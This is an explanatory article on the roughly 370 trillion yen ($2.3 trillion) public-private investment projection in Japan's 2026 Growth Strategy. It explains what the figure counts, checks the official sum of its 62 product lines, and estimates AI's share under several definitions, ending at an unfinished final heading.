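# The $2.3 trillion figure attached to Japan's 2026 AI and robotics plan: what it counts, AI's share and who pays

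## Identifying the programme behind the $2.3 trillion headline

The Japan Growth Strategy is the long-term economic programme that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government adopted on 21 July 2026. In it, the government estimates that companies and public bodies will together invest more than 370 trillion yen (about $2.3 trillion) in 17 favoured fields of technology and industry by fiscal 2040. AI is prominent among these fields, which also include shipbuilding, drugs, fusion energy and video games.

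The $2.3 trillion figure covers Japan's Growth Strategy as a whole, and the government has not yet decided how much of it will be public spending. The figure also appeared in a headline about Japan's plan for a domestic AI model and 10 million AI robots, but that plan has separate and far smaller funding.

The headline ran on 2 July 2026 on ZeroHedge, a US financial news and commentary website. ZeroHedge presented the AI model and the robots as the next step in a "$2.3 trillion plan", but its first paragraph correctly described the figure as 370 trillion yen of combined public and private investment across 17 areas. Someone who reads only the headline will probably conclude, wrongly, that Japan means to spend $2.3 trillion on robots.

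The two plans are nevertheless linked. The first item in the strategy's list of supported technologies is physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, above all in robots. The full Japanese text, *日本成長戦略* (2026) by 内閣官房 (the Cabinet Secretariat), refers to a separate roadmap for putting AI robots to work in 18 sectors, including construction, nursing care, farming and policing. The robot plan is therefore one part of a much larger strategy. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) put the reported investment in the AI model at around $6 billion, roughly a quarter of one per cent of $2.3 trillion. The developer is a consortium of companies called Noetra, and "sovereign" means that Japan would develop and control the model itself.

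### What the 370 trillion yen covers

The strategy uses "public-private investment" to mean combined spending by government and companies, without implying any particular split between them. It counts only investment inside Japan. The period ends with fiscal 2040, which runs until March 2041 because Japan's fiscal year starts in April. Headline writers tend to shorten this to "by 2040", as Takaichi did when she first announced the total.

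The official English summary, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Outline of the Japan's Growth Strategy* (2026), has the full list of the 17 strategic fields:

- AI and semiconductors
- digital technologies and cybersecurity
- information and telecommunications
- quantum technologies
- the defence industry
- aviation and space
- the ocean
- shipbuilding
- materials, including critical minerals
- synthetic biology and biotechnology
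- drug discovery and advanced medical care
- natural resources, energy security and decarbonisation
- fusion energy
- disaster management
- port logistics
- food technology
- content, meaning games, anime, manga, music and live-action film

Within these fields the government picked 62 "key products and technologies". It weighed the need to reduce risks at home (to economic security, for example), the chance of winning markets abroad, and how innovative the technology is. The 62 include AI robots, liquefied natural gas carriers, submarine cables, perovskite solar cells, cargo-handling equipment for ports, and manga. For each product the government drew up an investment roadmap that sets out the support on offer and the investment it expects. The 370 trillion yen is the total for all 62.

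The English outline has 64 entries, but green steel appears under both materials and energy, and biopharmaceuticals appear under both biotechnology and drug discovery. Without these repeats, the list has 62 products. The list the government published in March had 61, according to a Nomura Securities analysis cited in *日本擘劃未來藍圖* (楊, 2026), a Taiwanese news item. Under the strategy, the government may add products as markets and technologies change.

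### Who decides

Two advisory councils dealt with the figure before the Cabinet did, and Takaichi heads both. The Council for Japan's Growth Strategy compiles the strategy. Its minutes for 30 June, 内閣官房's *第６回日本成長戦略会議議事要旨* (2026), show Takaichi as chair and Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for the Growth Strategy, as one of two deputies. Its members include most of the ministers with a stake in the 17 fields, the heads of Keidanren (the main big-business federation) and the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, economists, and the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo. The Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy advises on the whole economy and the public finances, and prepares the Basic Policy, the yearly document that guides the next budget.

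Neither council can spend money. Their drafts go to the Japan Growth Strategy Headquarters, a Cabinet-level body, and then to the Cabinet. The funds come through annual budgets, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, must approve.

METI, the industry ministry, is in charge of the AI model and robot project, and it funds technology projects of this kind through an agency called NEDO. METI's minister also sits on the growth council, and Matsuo told the council's July meeting about a kickoff event for the physical AI project that METI had hosted the Thursday before, with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang present. Even with this overlap, readers can usually tell which programme a figure belongs to by checking who issued it. A funding notice from METI or NEDO concerns a particular project, while the 370 trillion yen figure comes from the Cabinet Secretariat and the two councils.

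### From press report to Cabinet decision

The press reported the figure before the government announced it. By the morning of 19 June 2026, the public broadcaster NHK had reported an estimate of about 370 trillion yen for the 17 fields up to fiscal 2040, which 楊 relayed that day. The business daily Nikkei carried a similar report, also on 19 June. *Japan to target $2.3 trillion public-private investment by 2040, Nikkei reports* (Yamazaki, 2026), the Reuters version, gave the sum in dollars. The story was still unconfirmed, as Nikkei had named no source and nobody answered when Reuters called the Prime Minister's Office on the Saturday, outside business hours.

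Takaichi confirmed the figure on 24 June at a joint meeting of the two councils. According to the prime minister's office (首相官邸, *経済財政諮問会議・日本成長戦略会議合同会議*, 2026), she told members that the investment expected for the 62 products exceeded 370 trillion yen, and called this very ambitious. The figure drew on the work of 17 working groups, one for each field, in which 186 people had taken part over 54 meetings. Jiji Press reported the same day, in *Japan Eyes 370 T. Yen in Strategic Investments by FY 2040*, that the government had "projected" the sum.

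That verb fits better than the "target" in the Reuters headline. In the final text, the Cabinet Secretariat describes the 370 trillion yen as the scale of investment that the government assumes "at present", provided that it carries out the support measures in the roadmaps. The strategy does set an investment target, 250 trillion yen of private capital investment in fiscal 2040, which is easy to confuse with the 370 trillion yen. The target covers the whole economy, while the 370 trillion yen is a total over many years that includes public money and covers only the 17 fields.

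On 30 June, the growth council discussed the first draft of the strategy, and the government announced the AI model and the 10 million robots. The shared date may partly explain why one headline combined the two plans two days later. When ZeroHedge published, the 370 trillion yen was an official projection in a strategy that the Cabinet had not yet adopted.

Adoption took a single day, 21 July. The councils met jointly from 10:30 to 11:18, and the minutes, 内閣府's *令和８年第11回経済財政諮問会議・第７回日本成長戦略会議 議事要旨* (2026) (内閣府 is the Cabinet Office), record no objection to the draft. Kiuchi then explained that the Headquarters would decide on both the strategy and the roadmaps, and that the Cabinet would afterwards adopt the strategy. The Headquarters held its meeting by circulating papers, according to its agenda, 内閣官房's *日本成長戦略本部（第２回） 議事次第* (2026). A published excerpt, 内閣's *日本成長戦略（抜粋）* (2026), is headed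 with the formal citation, a Cabinet decision of 21 July, Reiwa 8 (2026 in the Japanese calendar).

A Cabinet decision commits the ministries to a policy, but it is not a statute and releases no money. Takaichi told the councils that morning that the public part of the investment would be worked out in the budget process. The roadmaps, which give the amounts for individual products, have less formal standing than the strategy because, in Kiuchi's sequence, only the strategy went on to the Cabinet.

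The main change between the June drafts and the July text was the 250 trillion yen target, which Keidanren had proposed on 30 June to replace an older goal of 200 trillion. The 370 trillion yen figure did not change. It also appeared, again as an assumption, in the outline of that year's Basic Policy, 内閣府's *経済財政運営と改革の基本方針2026（案）* (2026). Noriko Endo, a council member and professor at Waseda University, cautioned that many of those present would have changed jobs or retired by 2040, and that such a distant goal blurs who is responsible for it. Two days later Li (2026), in *Japan loosens fiscal reins for JPY370 trillion AI, semiconductor strategy*, reported the approval in the trade press and gave the total as approximately $2.3 trillion.

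The government has not revised the figure since. At the growth council's meeting on 1 October, Takaichi asked for an action plan by the end of the year and gave no new total (首相官邸, *日本成長戦略会議*, 2026). The council saw a draft outline of the plan on 6 November, and the news agency Jiji's headline that day was *Japan Picks 28 Priority Items for 370-T.-Yen Investments* (2026).

Reports of that November meeting differ on the number of priorities. 日本時事新聞's *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示 首相、日銀ETFの追加売却益を新特別会計の財源に* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists 16 priorities, while Jiji reported 28. Both are probably right, because several of the 16 cover a whole field, such as content, quantum technologies, food technology and shipbuilding. Splitting those fields into the products on the official list gives 28.

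The year-end plan could cause more confusion. 日本時事新聞 reported that it will contain investment amounts for the five years to about 2030. Any total for those years will almost certainly be well below 370 trillion yen, but that would reflect the shorter period, not a cut. A revision would appear as a new cumulative amount to fiscal 2040. This is possible because the government plans to use the results of regular reviews to update the roadmaps.

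### Converting the yen into dollars

The $2.3 trillion figure is 370 trillion yen (370兆円, where 兆 means one trillion) converted to dollars. At the exchange rate Reuters printed under its story, 161.28 yen to the dollar, that amount is $2.294 trillion, which rounds to $2.3 trillion.

The total barely changes at the latest exchange rate. The Bank of Japan's daily foreign exchange sheet, *外国為替市況* (2026), gives a central rate of 160.94 yen for 4 December 2026, which makes the total $2.299 trillion. But the dollar had moved a good deal further during the year. Morningstar's *Dollar Loses 0.01% to 160.82 Yen* (2026), a Dow Jones data note, gives its 52-week high and low.

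| Rate used | Yen per dollar | 370 trillion yen in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar's 52-week low, 27 January 2026 | 152.197 | $2.431 trillion |
| Reuters story, 19 June 2026 | 161.28 | $2.294 trillion |
| Dollar's 52-week high, 28 July 2026 | 163.869 | $2.258 trillion |
| Bank of Japan, 4 December 2026 | 160.94 | $2.299 trillion |

The dollar value of the same yen total differs by about $173 billion between the January and July exchange rates, nearly 30 times the sum reported for the AI model. The total rounds to $2.3 trillion at any rate between roughly 157.4 and 164.4 yen to the dollar. At January's rate, the same plan would round to $2.4 trillion.

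Anyone quoting the figure does best to give the yen amount first, keep the words "more than", and add the dollar amount with the date of its exchange rate. The dollar amount is only a rough guide to scale, because companies and ministries will spend the money in yen until March 2041 and nobody knows what exchange rates will be.

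## Checking how the 370 trillion yen was added up

Officials reached the 370 trillion yen by forecasting the investment in each of the 62 products, adding the forecasts together and removing the double counting. 内閣府's *戦略17分野の「主要な製品・技術等」における官民投資額*, a two-page paper for the joint council meeting of 24 June 2026, gives the method on the first page and the amounts on the second. The version for the July meeting, 内閣府's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）*, has the same amounts and an extra page on economic effects.

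### From interviews to a total

The official method has five steps.

1. A working group of academics, think-tank researchers and company representatives decided how Japan could win in the market for a product and what was holding investment back. It then drafted a roadmap of support, including help with investment at home, measures to create demand, better conditions for locating in Japan, and international cooperation.
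2. The ministry in charge took the draft roadmap as its premise, asked leading companies and industry bodies what they planned or expected to invest, and added up the answers.
3. Where a market has many smaller players, or where the years lie beyond companies' plans, officials extrapolated. They started from the interviews and applied growth rates and trends in the product's market or in investment.
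4. For public spending, officials drew up a scenario of how fast each technology would move from research through demonstration and commercialisation to mass production. They then made what they call mechanical assumptions about the government's involvement at each stage.
5. Officials removed overlaps between products and totalled the rest.

Takaichi told the June meeting she had heard that officials consulted nearly 100 people from private companies for one field. But the companies interviewed were assuming that the support in the roadmaps would be provided, and firms that hope for subsidies have some reason to give generous forecasts. The minutes of that meeting, from 内閣 (the Cabinet), also record Noriko Endo's reminder that the government cannot force companies to invest in the fields it has chosen.

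The estimates for the later years probably depend more on extrapolation than on the interviews. Ten companies described their investments to the growth council on 6 November, and the plans reported in 日本時事新聞's *成長戦略の実行計画案、重点16項目を提示* (2026) end well before 2040. The memory-chip maker Kioxia plans to invest about 5 trillion yen by 2032, including its joint-venture partner's share. Kawasaki Heavy Industries plans to invest about 550 billion yen up to fiscal 2030, and the drug company Chugai at least 1.5 trillion yen over five years. If these horizons are typical, the estimates for most of the 2030s depend on assumed growth rates. The government's table gives a single amount for each product, so readers cannot separate what companies reported from what officials extrapolated.

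Short accounts of the method tend to leave out this step. *Commentary on the Council on Economic and Fiscal Policy (June 24, 2026)* (Nagahama, 2026) is a useful English summary by an economist who attended the meeting, but it mentions only that companies' plans and outlooks were added up. Someone relying on it could easily believe that the whole total came from companies' own figures.

Many of the amounts were also set quickly. In April, the Cabinet released draft roadmaps for products including vertical AI (AI built for one industry or kind of work), data centres and self-driving, and left the working groups to settle the investment details by the summer. The data-centre item grew to include batteries between April and June, and is now the second-largest in the table.

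The roadmaps, 内閣府's *戦略17分野における「主要な製品・技術等」の官民投資ロードマップ（案）* (2026), count research and development as investment, as well as factories and equipment. The robot roadmap also includes government purchases of robots and other industries' spending on installing them. Money in the total may therefore be spent on making a product or on buying it.

### Adding up the published lines

The table below lists all 62 products, in trillions of yen, so that readers can check the sum. The amounts are the government's, but the field totals and the grand total are unofficial sums. The government lists green steel and biopharmaceuticals under two fields each, and they appear here only under the first. A year in brackets marks an amount that covers a period ending before fiscal 2040.

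| Field | Products and amounts | Field total |
|---|---|---|
| AI and semiconductors | Semiconductors 68.0; vertical AI 23.1; physical AI 10.5 | 101.6 |
| Digital and cybersecurity | Cloud, data centres and batteries 32.7 (2035); self-driving 8.2; public-sector digital systems 7.4 (2035); medical IT 5.2; security products 1.0 (2035); data platforms 0.9 (2035) | 55.4 |
| Information and telecommunications | Next-generation wireless 20.5; all-optical networks 5.9; submarine cables 2.4 | 28.8 |
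| Quantum | Computing 10.3; communications 1.5; sensing 1.4 | 13.2 |
| Defence | Dual-use technology 4.3; small drones 0.4; naval vessels 0.34 (2026 only) | 5.0 |
| Aviation and space | Satellites 6.4; lunar and low-orbit technology 5.6; airliners 3.5; rockets and launch sites 2.3; flying cars 0.4; unmanned aircraft 0.3 | 18.5 |
| Ocean | Marine drones 1.2; maritime monitoring 1.2; seabed development 0.9 | 3.3 |
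| Shipbuilding | Next-generation ships 1.0 (2034); ship repair 0.1 (2035); liquefied natural gas carriers, no figure | 1.1 |
| Materials | Mineral refining and recycling 6.3; new composites 5.2; green steel 4.2; low-carbon metals 0.7; innovative metals 0.3; permanent magnets 0.2 | 16.9 |
| Synthetic biology | Biopharmaceuticals and regenerative medicine 20.8; biomanufacturing 12.8 | 33.6 |
| Drugs and medical care | First- and best-in-class drugs 23.4; advanced devices 11.6; infectious-disease products 7.2; health-data services 1.1 | 43.3 |
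| Energy and decarbonisation | Hydrogen 6.2; offshore wind 5.1; new nuclear reactors 5.0; new solar cells 4.1; low-carbon chemicals 3.2; geothermal 1.0 | 24.6 |
| Fusion energy | Fusion 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Disaster management | Disaster technology 2.6 (2030) | 2.6 |
| Port logistics | Warehouses 0.6; cargo-handling equipment 0.4; digital port systems 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Food technology | Plant factories 4.6; land-based fish farming 2.9; food machinery 1.2; novel foods 1.0 | 9.7 |
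| Content | Games 24.5; anime 3.3; music 3.0; manga 1.6; live action 1.3 (all 2033) | 33.7 |
| **All fields** | | **395.6** |

The lines add up to about 395.6 trillion yen. The official total is given only as "over 370 trillion", so the sum exceeds it by up to 25.6 trillion. Rounding cannot explain the gap, because sixty of the lines are rounded to the nearest 0.1 trillion, which could shift the sum by 3 trillion at most.

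The most likely explanation is that officials removed overlaps that the table does not label. One possible overlap is private investment in data centres, which is included in the roadmap for public-sector digital systems, although data centres also have their own line. Another is batteries, which fall under physical AI as robot parts and are also included in the data-centre line. The ministries avoided other overlaps beforehand by leaving data centres out of the physical AI and vertical AI roadmaps and covering them in the cloud line.

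A mistake in removing repeats could also explain the figure. The two labelled repeats, green steel and biopharmaceuticals, are worth 25.0 trillion yen together. If someone deleted both copies of each instead of one, the total would be 370.6 trillion, which is also "over 370". This may be a coincidence, and we can't tell from the paper because it does not show the deductions.

The official 370 trillion yen is the better figure for the size of the whole programme, since the 395.6 trillion yen sum of the lines almost certainly contains some double counting. The choice of total matters more when calculating a share. Semiconductors are 17.2% of the sum of the lines but 18.4% of the official total. The first percentage is more consistent because the semiconductor figure and the sum both still include the unlabelled overlaps.

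The seven largest forecasts in the table make up more than half of the sum. The 17 forecasts of 1 trillion yen or less total under 10 trillion yen, so a 15% error in the semiconductor forecast would be larger than all of them combined.

### Uneven periods and missing amounts

The official total of 370 trillion yen covers 15 years because it includes both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2040. Some descriptions call it a 14-year figure, probably because 2040 minus 2026 is 14. The difference affects only the yearly average, which is 24.7 trillion yen over 15 years and 26.4 trillion over 14.

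Thirteen lines, worth 79.7 trillion yen or a fifth of the sum, end before fiscal 2040. All five content lines end in fiscal 2033, and the line for cloud services, data centres and batteries ends in fiscal 2035. Kiuchi told the June meeting that the government says "over" 370 trillion partly because it could not calculate figures for some products as far as fiscal 2040.

These end dates distort comparisons between products. The 68.0 trillion yen total for semiconductors is almost three times the 24.5 trillion for games. But if the count starts in fiscal 2026, semiconductors average 4.5 trillion a year over 15 years, only about one and a half times the games average of about 3.1 trillion over eight years.

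If spending on all 13 lines continued at its average yearly pace through the missing years to fiscal 2040, the total would rise by about 61 trillion yen. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because spending on data centres or games could rise or fall sharply after the mid-2030s.

Some amounts are missing altogether or are placeholders:

- Liquefied natural gas carriers have no figure, because the parties are still discussing them. The government added them to the list in June, which raised the number of products to 62 and the total by nothing.
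- Naval vessels have only the fiscal 2026 budget, about 340 billion yen, and the government expects more for them and for small drones once it revises its main security documents.
- Disaster technology has 2.6 trillion yen to fiscal 2030. The government also expects an unspecified part of a separate resilience plan, worth a little over 20 trillion yen, to count as investment.
- The fusion estimate assumes a single demonstration power plant.

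The 6.3 trillion yen for mineral refining and recycling includes mines and smelters abroad, although the strategy's text calls the 370 trillion yen domestic investment. The notes to the table say "mainly" domestic. The overseas part of the 6.3 trillion may be large. The Cabinet Office estimates that this line would have economic effects of just 1.1 trillion yen, excluding the overseas projects, while the effects exceed the investment for every other product with an estimate. The paper does not say whether officials took the overseas money out of the 370 trillion.

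### Figures that are easy to confuse with the total

Several other large yen figures appear in the same documents, sometimes in the same paragraph.

| Figure | What it measures | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 370 trillion yen | Public and private investment in the 62 products | Total for fiscal 2026–2040 | Projection |
| 250 trillion yen | Private investment in the whole economy | Fiscal 2040 alone | Target since July 2026 |
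| 200 trillion yen | Private investment in the whole economy | Fiscal 2040 alone | Earlier target, from January 2025 |
| 230 trillion yen | Private capital investment in the whole economy | 2040 alone | Model result |
| 410 trillion yen | Private capital investment that the strategy would bring about | Total to fiscal 2040 | Model result |
| 443.3 trillion yen | "Economic ripple effects" of semiconductors | Total to fiscal 2040 | Estimate |

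The 370 trillion yen averages about 25 trillion yen a year over 15 years. That is about a tenth of the 250 trillion yen target, which is for a single year.

JST's *Toward a "Strong and Prosperous Japan"* (2026), a news article that the Japan Science and Technology Agency translated into English, gives both the 370 trillion yen and a figure of 230 trillion yen. The 230 trillion is one year's private investment in the whole economy, in a model run where the strategy succeeds. It is not the private share of the 370 trillion, so the difference of 140 trillion is not the amount the state will pay.

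The 410 trillion yen comes from the same model. Kiuchi told the June meeting that it exceeded the 370 trillion yen in the roadmaps, which suggests he was comparing two estimates. Takaichi called it "further" domestic investment, so a listener could reasonably have added the two to get 780 trillion yen. Kiuchi's wording is safer to rely on, because both figures would presumably include private spending on the 62 products.

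The ripple effects are an estimate of extra production across the economy, not investment. They are calculated with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The calculation starts with the investment in a product and the increase in output that the investment makes possible. It adds the extra business for suppliers of parts and raw materials, then the further production that would follow as households spend their higher incomes and companies invest more. Because the calculation includes the expected output as well as the investment, the result can be many times the investment. For self-driving, the ripple effects are 187.3 trillion yen, almost 23 times the investment of 8.2 trillion yen.

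The Cabinet Office warns that these estimates cannot be added up, because the effects of different products overlap. A self-driving car needs semiconductors, for example, so the same chip sales could appear under both products. Adding the 60 published estimates anyway gives about 3,080 trillion yen, more than eight times the investment total. Ministers also add estimates together on a smaller scale. At the June meeting, Jiro Akama, the minister for ocean policy, gave ripple effects of 20.3 trillion yen for his field, which is exactly the sum of the estimates for its three products.

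### How the figure may change

Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo and a member of the growth council, welcomed the 370 trillion yen figure at the June meeting but warned that it must not take on a life of its own. He saw the investment as a way to renew industry around AI and to make Japan less dependent on other countries and harder for them to do without. A headline that shortens the strategy to "$2.3 trillion plan" does what he feared, because it gives the number without the purpose.

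Other members disagreed more about how firmly to hold to the number than about the number itself. Goushi Kataoka, chief economist at PwC Consulting, considered 370 trillion yen the minimum necessary but thought large fields such as AI and semiconductors would face questions about feasibility. Miku Hirano, who runs the AI company Cinnamon, wanted rules for giving up on products that miss their targets, including who decides. She would not hold investments meant to protect supplies to the success rates applied to start-ups, since some industries take decades to rebuild once lost. Tomoko Namba, chair of the internet company DeNA, said even half-yearly reviews would be too slow in some fields and asked for more frequent or unscheduled ones.

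The government had already promised to revise the estimate. Ministries will first re-examine the amounts, including the mechanical assumptions about public spending, as they prepare the budget. They will then refine the figures through regular reviews and revise the roadmaps "at an appropriate time", but the June paper gives no date.

Under the draft for the year-end action plan, ministries will set targets and performance indicators in advance, and the working groups will check progress and monitor what foreign competitors do, according to 日本時事新聞. Takaichi said on 6 November that the plan would contain firmer amounts for public and private investment, according to 内閣's record of her remarks.

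A new total will need checking line by line against the June table, because it could rise without anyone planning to invest more. The government has said it will add the amounts for any new products to the total. Extending the five content lines from fiscal 2033 to fiscal 2040 at their present average pace would by itself add about 29 trillion yen. The number of products and each line's end year need checking before the amounts.

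## Working out AI's share of the total

AI makes up about 3% of the 370 trillion yen if only robots count as AI, and 39% if chips, data centres and self-driving cars count too. The government does not publish a figure for AI alone. It publishes amounts for a field called "AI and semiconductors", but two-thirds of the investment in that field is for semiconductors.

The table below starts with robots and adds one product line at a time. The yen amount for each line is the government's, while the running totals, dollar values and shares are unofficial calculations.

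| What counts as AI | Line added (trillion yen) | Running total (trillion yen) | In dollars | Share of 370 trillion | Share of 395.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical AI, mainly robots | 10.5 | 10.5 | $65 billion | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Plus vertical AI | 23.1 | 33.6 | $209 billion | 9% | 8% |
| Plus semiconductors | 68.0 | 101.6 | $631 billion | 27% | 26% |
| Plus cloud, data centres and batteries | 32.7 | 134.3 | $834 billion | 36% | 34% |
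| Plus self-driving | 8.2 | 142.5 | $885 billion | 39% | 36% |

The dollar values use the Bank of Japan's rate for 4 December 2026. Most readers will want the share of 370 trillion yen, the figure in the headlines. The last column instead gives the share of the sum of the published lines, which is the more consistent base.

For most purposes, the best figure for AI's share is 33.6 trillion yen, or about 9% of the total. This covers AI models, the software and robots that use them, and the cost of deploying them. The 101.6 trillion yen figure is also sound, as long as it is labelled "AI and semiconductors".

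### What each line would buy

The physical AI line is mostly for robots. According to 内閣府 (the Cabinet Office), physical AI could in principle run almost any machine, but officials built the roadmap around robots because they considered robots an especially promising use and had many market forecasts for them. The 10.5 trillion yen covers research and factories for AI robots and for parts such as motors, reduction gears and sensors, as well as the AI models that control the robots. Government purchases under this line would be for uses such as disaster response, construction and defence.

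Vertical AI, which combines data, a model and an application for one field, is closer to what most people mean by AI at work. The government has picked 19 priority fields, among them manufacturing, finance, drug discovery, medical care, education, defence and scientific research. Developers would spend their part of the 23.1 trillion yen on researchers, models, applications and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They would also adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users would spend theirs on installing the systems, preparing data and finding people who understand both AI and the field. The 23.1 trillion yen also includes investment in new businesses and in reorganising whole industries, so some of it may have little to do with software.

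Semiconductors are by far the largest line, at 68.0 trillion yen. The line's official name is "semiconductors that form the core of physical intelligent systems", meaning machines that combine AI with computing, control, movement and sensing. That sounds like chips for robots, but the line is much broader. It covers research, design centres and factories for several kinds of chip:

- advanced logic and memory chips, which data centres need for AI
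- microcontrollers and sensors, which let a machine control its movements and detect its surroundings
- analog and older types of chip, which cars and industrial equipment use in large numbers

The line also covers electronic components other than chips, staff training and the infrastructure that new plants need. The roadmap does not list future factories. It mentions two projects, by the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in Kumamoto and the state-backed Japanese company Rapidus in Hokkaido, as examples of how chip plants help a local economy.

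The 32.7 trillion yen line for cloud services, data centres and batteries is the hardest to classify. The physical AI and vertical AI lines leave out data centres, so an AI total that covers computing costs has to include this line. The line includes batteries because data centres need a steady power supply. The Cabinet Office expects AI data centres to need batteries that deliver a lot of power at once, and it considers Japanese companies strong in that technology.

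But the line also covers batteries for electric cars and power grids, and the government gives no breakdown. The cloud part isn't all for AI either, because some of the money would help companies and public bodies replace old computer systems. If only half of the line were for AI, the share that includes data centres would be 32% instead of 36%. Half is an assumption, used to show how much the missing breakdown matters.

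Self-driving raises a similar problem because the roadmap does not separate spending on AI software from spending on vehicle production lines. Its 8.2 trillion yen covers both, along with mobile base stations and the computing power to develop the software. The government expects the core of the technology to become "end-to-end" AI, in which a single model does everything from recognising the surroundings to choosing a path.

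### The market targets

In the strategy, 内閣 (the Cabinet) sets a market target for each of these lines.

| Line | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Physical AI | Over 30% of the world market for AI robots, worth 20 trillion yen | 2040 |
| Vertical AI | At least 5 trillion yen of the world market, including Japan | 2030 |
| Semiconductors | Sales of chips made in Japan: 15 trillion yen, then 40 trillion yen | 2030, 2040 |
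| Cloud, data centres and batteries | A domestic cloud market of 30 trillion yen; three times today's battery-related sales | 2035 |
| Self-driving | About 25% of world sales of self-driving vehicles | 2030s |

The yen targets are for sales or market size in a single year, so they are not part of the 370 trillion yen. For chips, the 40 trillion yen target is what chipmakers in Japan would sell in 2040 alone, while the 68.0 trillion yen is what companies and the state would invest over 15 years.

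The robot target of 20 trillion yen is more than 20 times the roughly 0.9 trillion yen of industrial and service robots that Japanese companies now sell. That estimate combines about 70% of the world market for industrial robots, worth about 0.8 trillion yen, with little more than 10% of the market for service robots, worth about 2.8 trillion yen. The target relies on a forecast that the AI robot market will reach about 60 trillion yen by 2040. If the market reached only half that size, a one-third share would be worth 10 trillion yen, so Japan could meet the percentage target and miss the yen target by half.

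The chip target for 2040 is eight times the 2020 level, according to *Japan to draft roadmap for Physical AI and semiconductors* (Seo, 2026), which cites Nikkei. Much of the rise would come from growth in the world market. The government expects that market to exceed about 140 trillion yen by 2030, so the 2030 sales target of 15 trillion yen would be around 11% of it. Japan's share is now below 10%, after a peak of about 50% decades ago. Meeting the 2030 target would therefore do little more than keep that share steady, and most of the recovery would have to come in the 2030s. Because the target counts chips made in Japan, output from foreign-owned plants such as TSMC's would presumably count towards it.

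Even if Japanese companies won the entire domestic market for vertical AI, which the government expects to reach about 3 trillion yen in 2030, they would need another 2 trillion yen in sales abroad to meet the 2030 target. Vertical AI has no target for the 2030s, although two-thirds of its investment period falls after fiscal 2030.

Under the self-driving target, Japanese carmakers would have the same share of self-driving vehicles as they now have of all vehicles. They are starting behind companies such as Waymo, which already run driverless taxis in the United States, while most Japanese projects are still trials. An earlier test will be the roadmap's goal of having 10,000 self-driving buses, taxis, trucks and other service vehicles on Japan's roads by the end of fiscal 2030.

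### Whether chips count as AI

The choice that changes the answer most is whether to include semiconductors, because they raise AI's share from 9% to 27%.

The case for including chips is that AI cannot run without them and is the main reason for investing in more of them. JIPDEC's *令和8年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2026), a Japanese digital-policy institute's report of a seminar on METI's plans, puts the world chip market at about 107 trillion yen in 2025 and about 189 trillion in 2035, and names AI data centres as a source of growth. The government also plans AI and chips together. Under an approach it calls "System to Silicon", it starts from what a robot or car has to do and works back to the chips needed. A country that wants to depend less on foreign AI also gains little from its own models if it cannot get the chips to run them.

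The argument against counting the chip line as AI is that a large part of it is for other things. The roadmap covers chips and components for the car industry, and it describes semiconductors as basic parts of smartphones, cars and medical equipment. A microcontroller in a car's window motor is a semiconductor, but hardly anyone would call it AI. Japan would need many of these chips even without AI.

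The market forecast is not enough to work out AI's share. It projects growth from 107 trillion yen to 189 trillion yen in 2035, an increase of 82 trillion. Even if AI were responsible for all of that increase, it would be 43% of the 2035 market. AI's full share would be higher because AI already uses some of today's chips, but the forecast does not show by how much. The forecast also covers worldwide sales, and Japan's factories may make a different mix of chips.

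Since the government does not say how much of the chip investment is for AI, the most useful approach is to make the assumption visible:

AI's share = (33.6 + 68.0 × the fraction of chip investment that is for AI) ÷ 370

If none of the chip line counts as AI, AI's share of the total is 9%. If half counts, the share is 18%, and if all of it counts, 27%. Each additional tenth of the chip line adds about 1.8 percentage points. A writer who wants a single number for "AI including its chips" could reasonably use 18%, but would have to explain that counting half is a guess.

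### Which definition suits which question

Of the $2.3 trillion, 10.5 trillion yen, or 2.8%, is for robots, which is the share relevant to the ZeroHedge headline. The grant to Noetra for the AI model is much smaller. The government also counts self-driving cars as physical AI, but lists them on a separate line in another field. Adding the two lines gives 18.7 trillion yen for physical AI, or 5% of the total.

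The figure to use for how much Japan expects to invest in developing and using AI is the 33.6 trillion yen for physical and vertical AI. It excludes computing, but it includes only items that the government itself calls AI.

The 101.6 trillion yen figure is the right one for questions about industrial policy, such as how AI and chips rank against drugs or energy, because it follows the government's own grouping and can be compared with the totals for the other 16 fields.

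The right figure to compare with AI spending abroad depends on whether that spending includes chip factories. A cloud company's AI budget usually covers data centres and the chips inside them, but not the factories that made the chips. The closest match in Japan's list is the sum of the physical AI, vertical AI and data-centre lines, without the semiconductor line. That comes to 66.3 trillion yen, or 18% of the total, which is still too high because it includes car and grid batteries. The 134.3 trillion yen figure is a better match for a national figure that includes chip factories.

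The widest total, 142.5 trillion yen, is useful for asking how much of the strategy depends on AI doing well, but there is no obvious reason to exclude eight other lines that the government also links to AI. It describes optical networks and submarine cables as infrastructure for an AI society, and next-generation wireless as a way to connect everything to AI and the cloud. It wants AI agents in public offices, data platforms that prepare company data for AI, and security products for "the AI era". The lines for advanced medical devices and new composite materials have AI in their official names. Adding all eight brings the total to 197.4 trillion yen, or 53% of the programme, but "AI-related" is then too broad a category to be very informative about anything in it.

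### How exact the shares are

The percentages are less precise than they look, though rounding is the smallest reason. The official total is "over 370 trillion", and if it were actually 379 trillion, the share for AI and semiconductors would still be 27%.

Overlaps matter more. Besides batteries, sensors appear in both the robot and chip roadmaps, and the data-centre line may also include computing power for self-driving software. The sum of the lines exceeds the official total by up to 25.6 trillion yen. If all of that excess came from double counting in the four lines that make up the 134.3 trillion yen, their share would be 29%, not 36%. That is an extreme case, since some of the overlaps are probably in other fields.

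Some lines in the total end before fiscal 2040, including data centres, which stop in fiscal 2035. Extending each of these lines to fiscal 2040 at its average pace would raise both the data-centre amount and the total, which would reach about 431 trillion yen. AI's share including data centres would be 35%, almost the same as before. The share for AI and semiconductors would fall from 27% to 24%, because all three of its lines already run to fiscal 2040 and only the total would grow.

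These shares are therefore best quoted as whole percentages, with the word "about". If two articles differ by two or three percentage points, they may be using different totals rather than reporting a change in the plan.

### How "nearly a third" comes about

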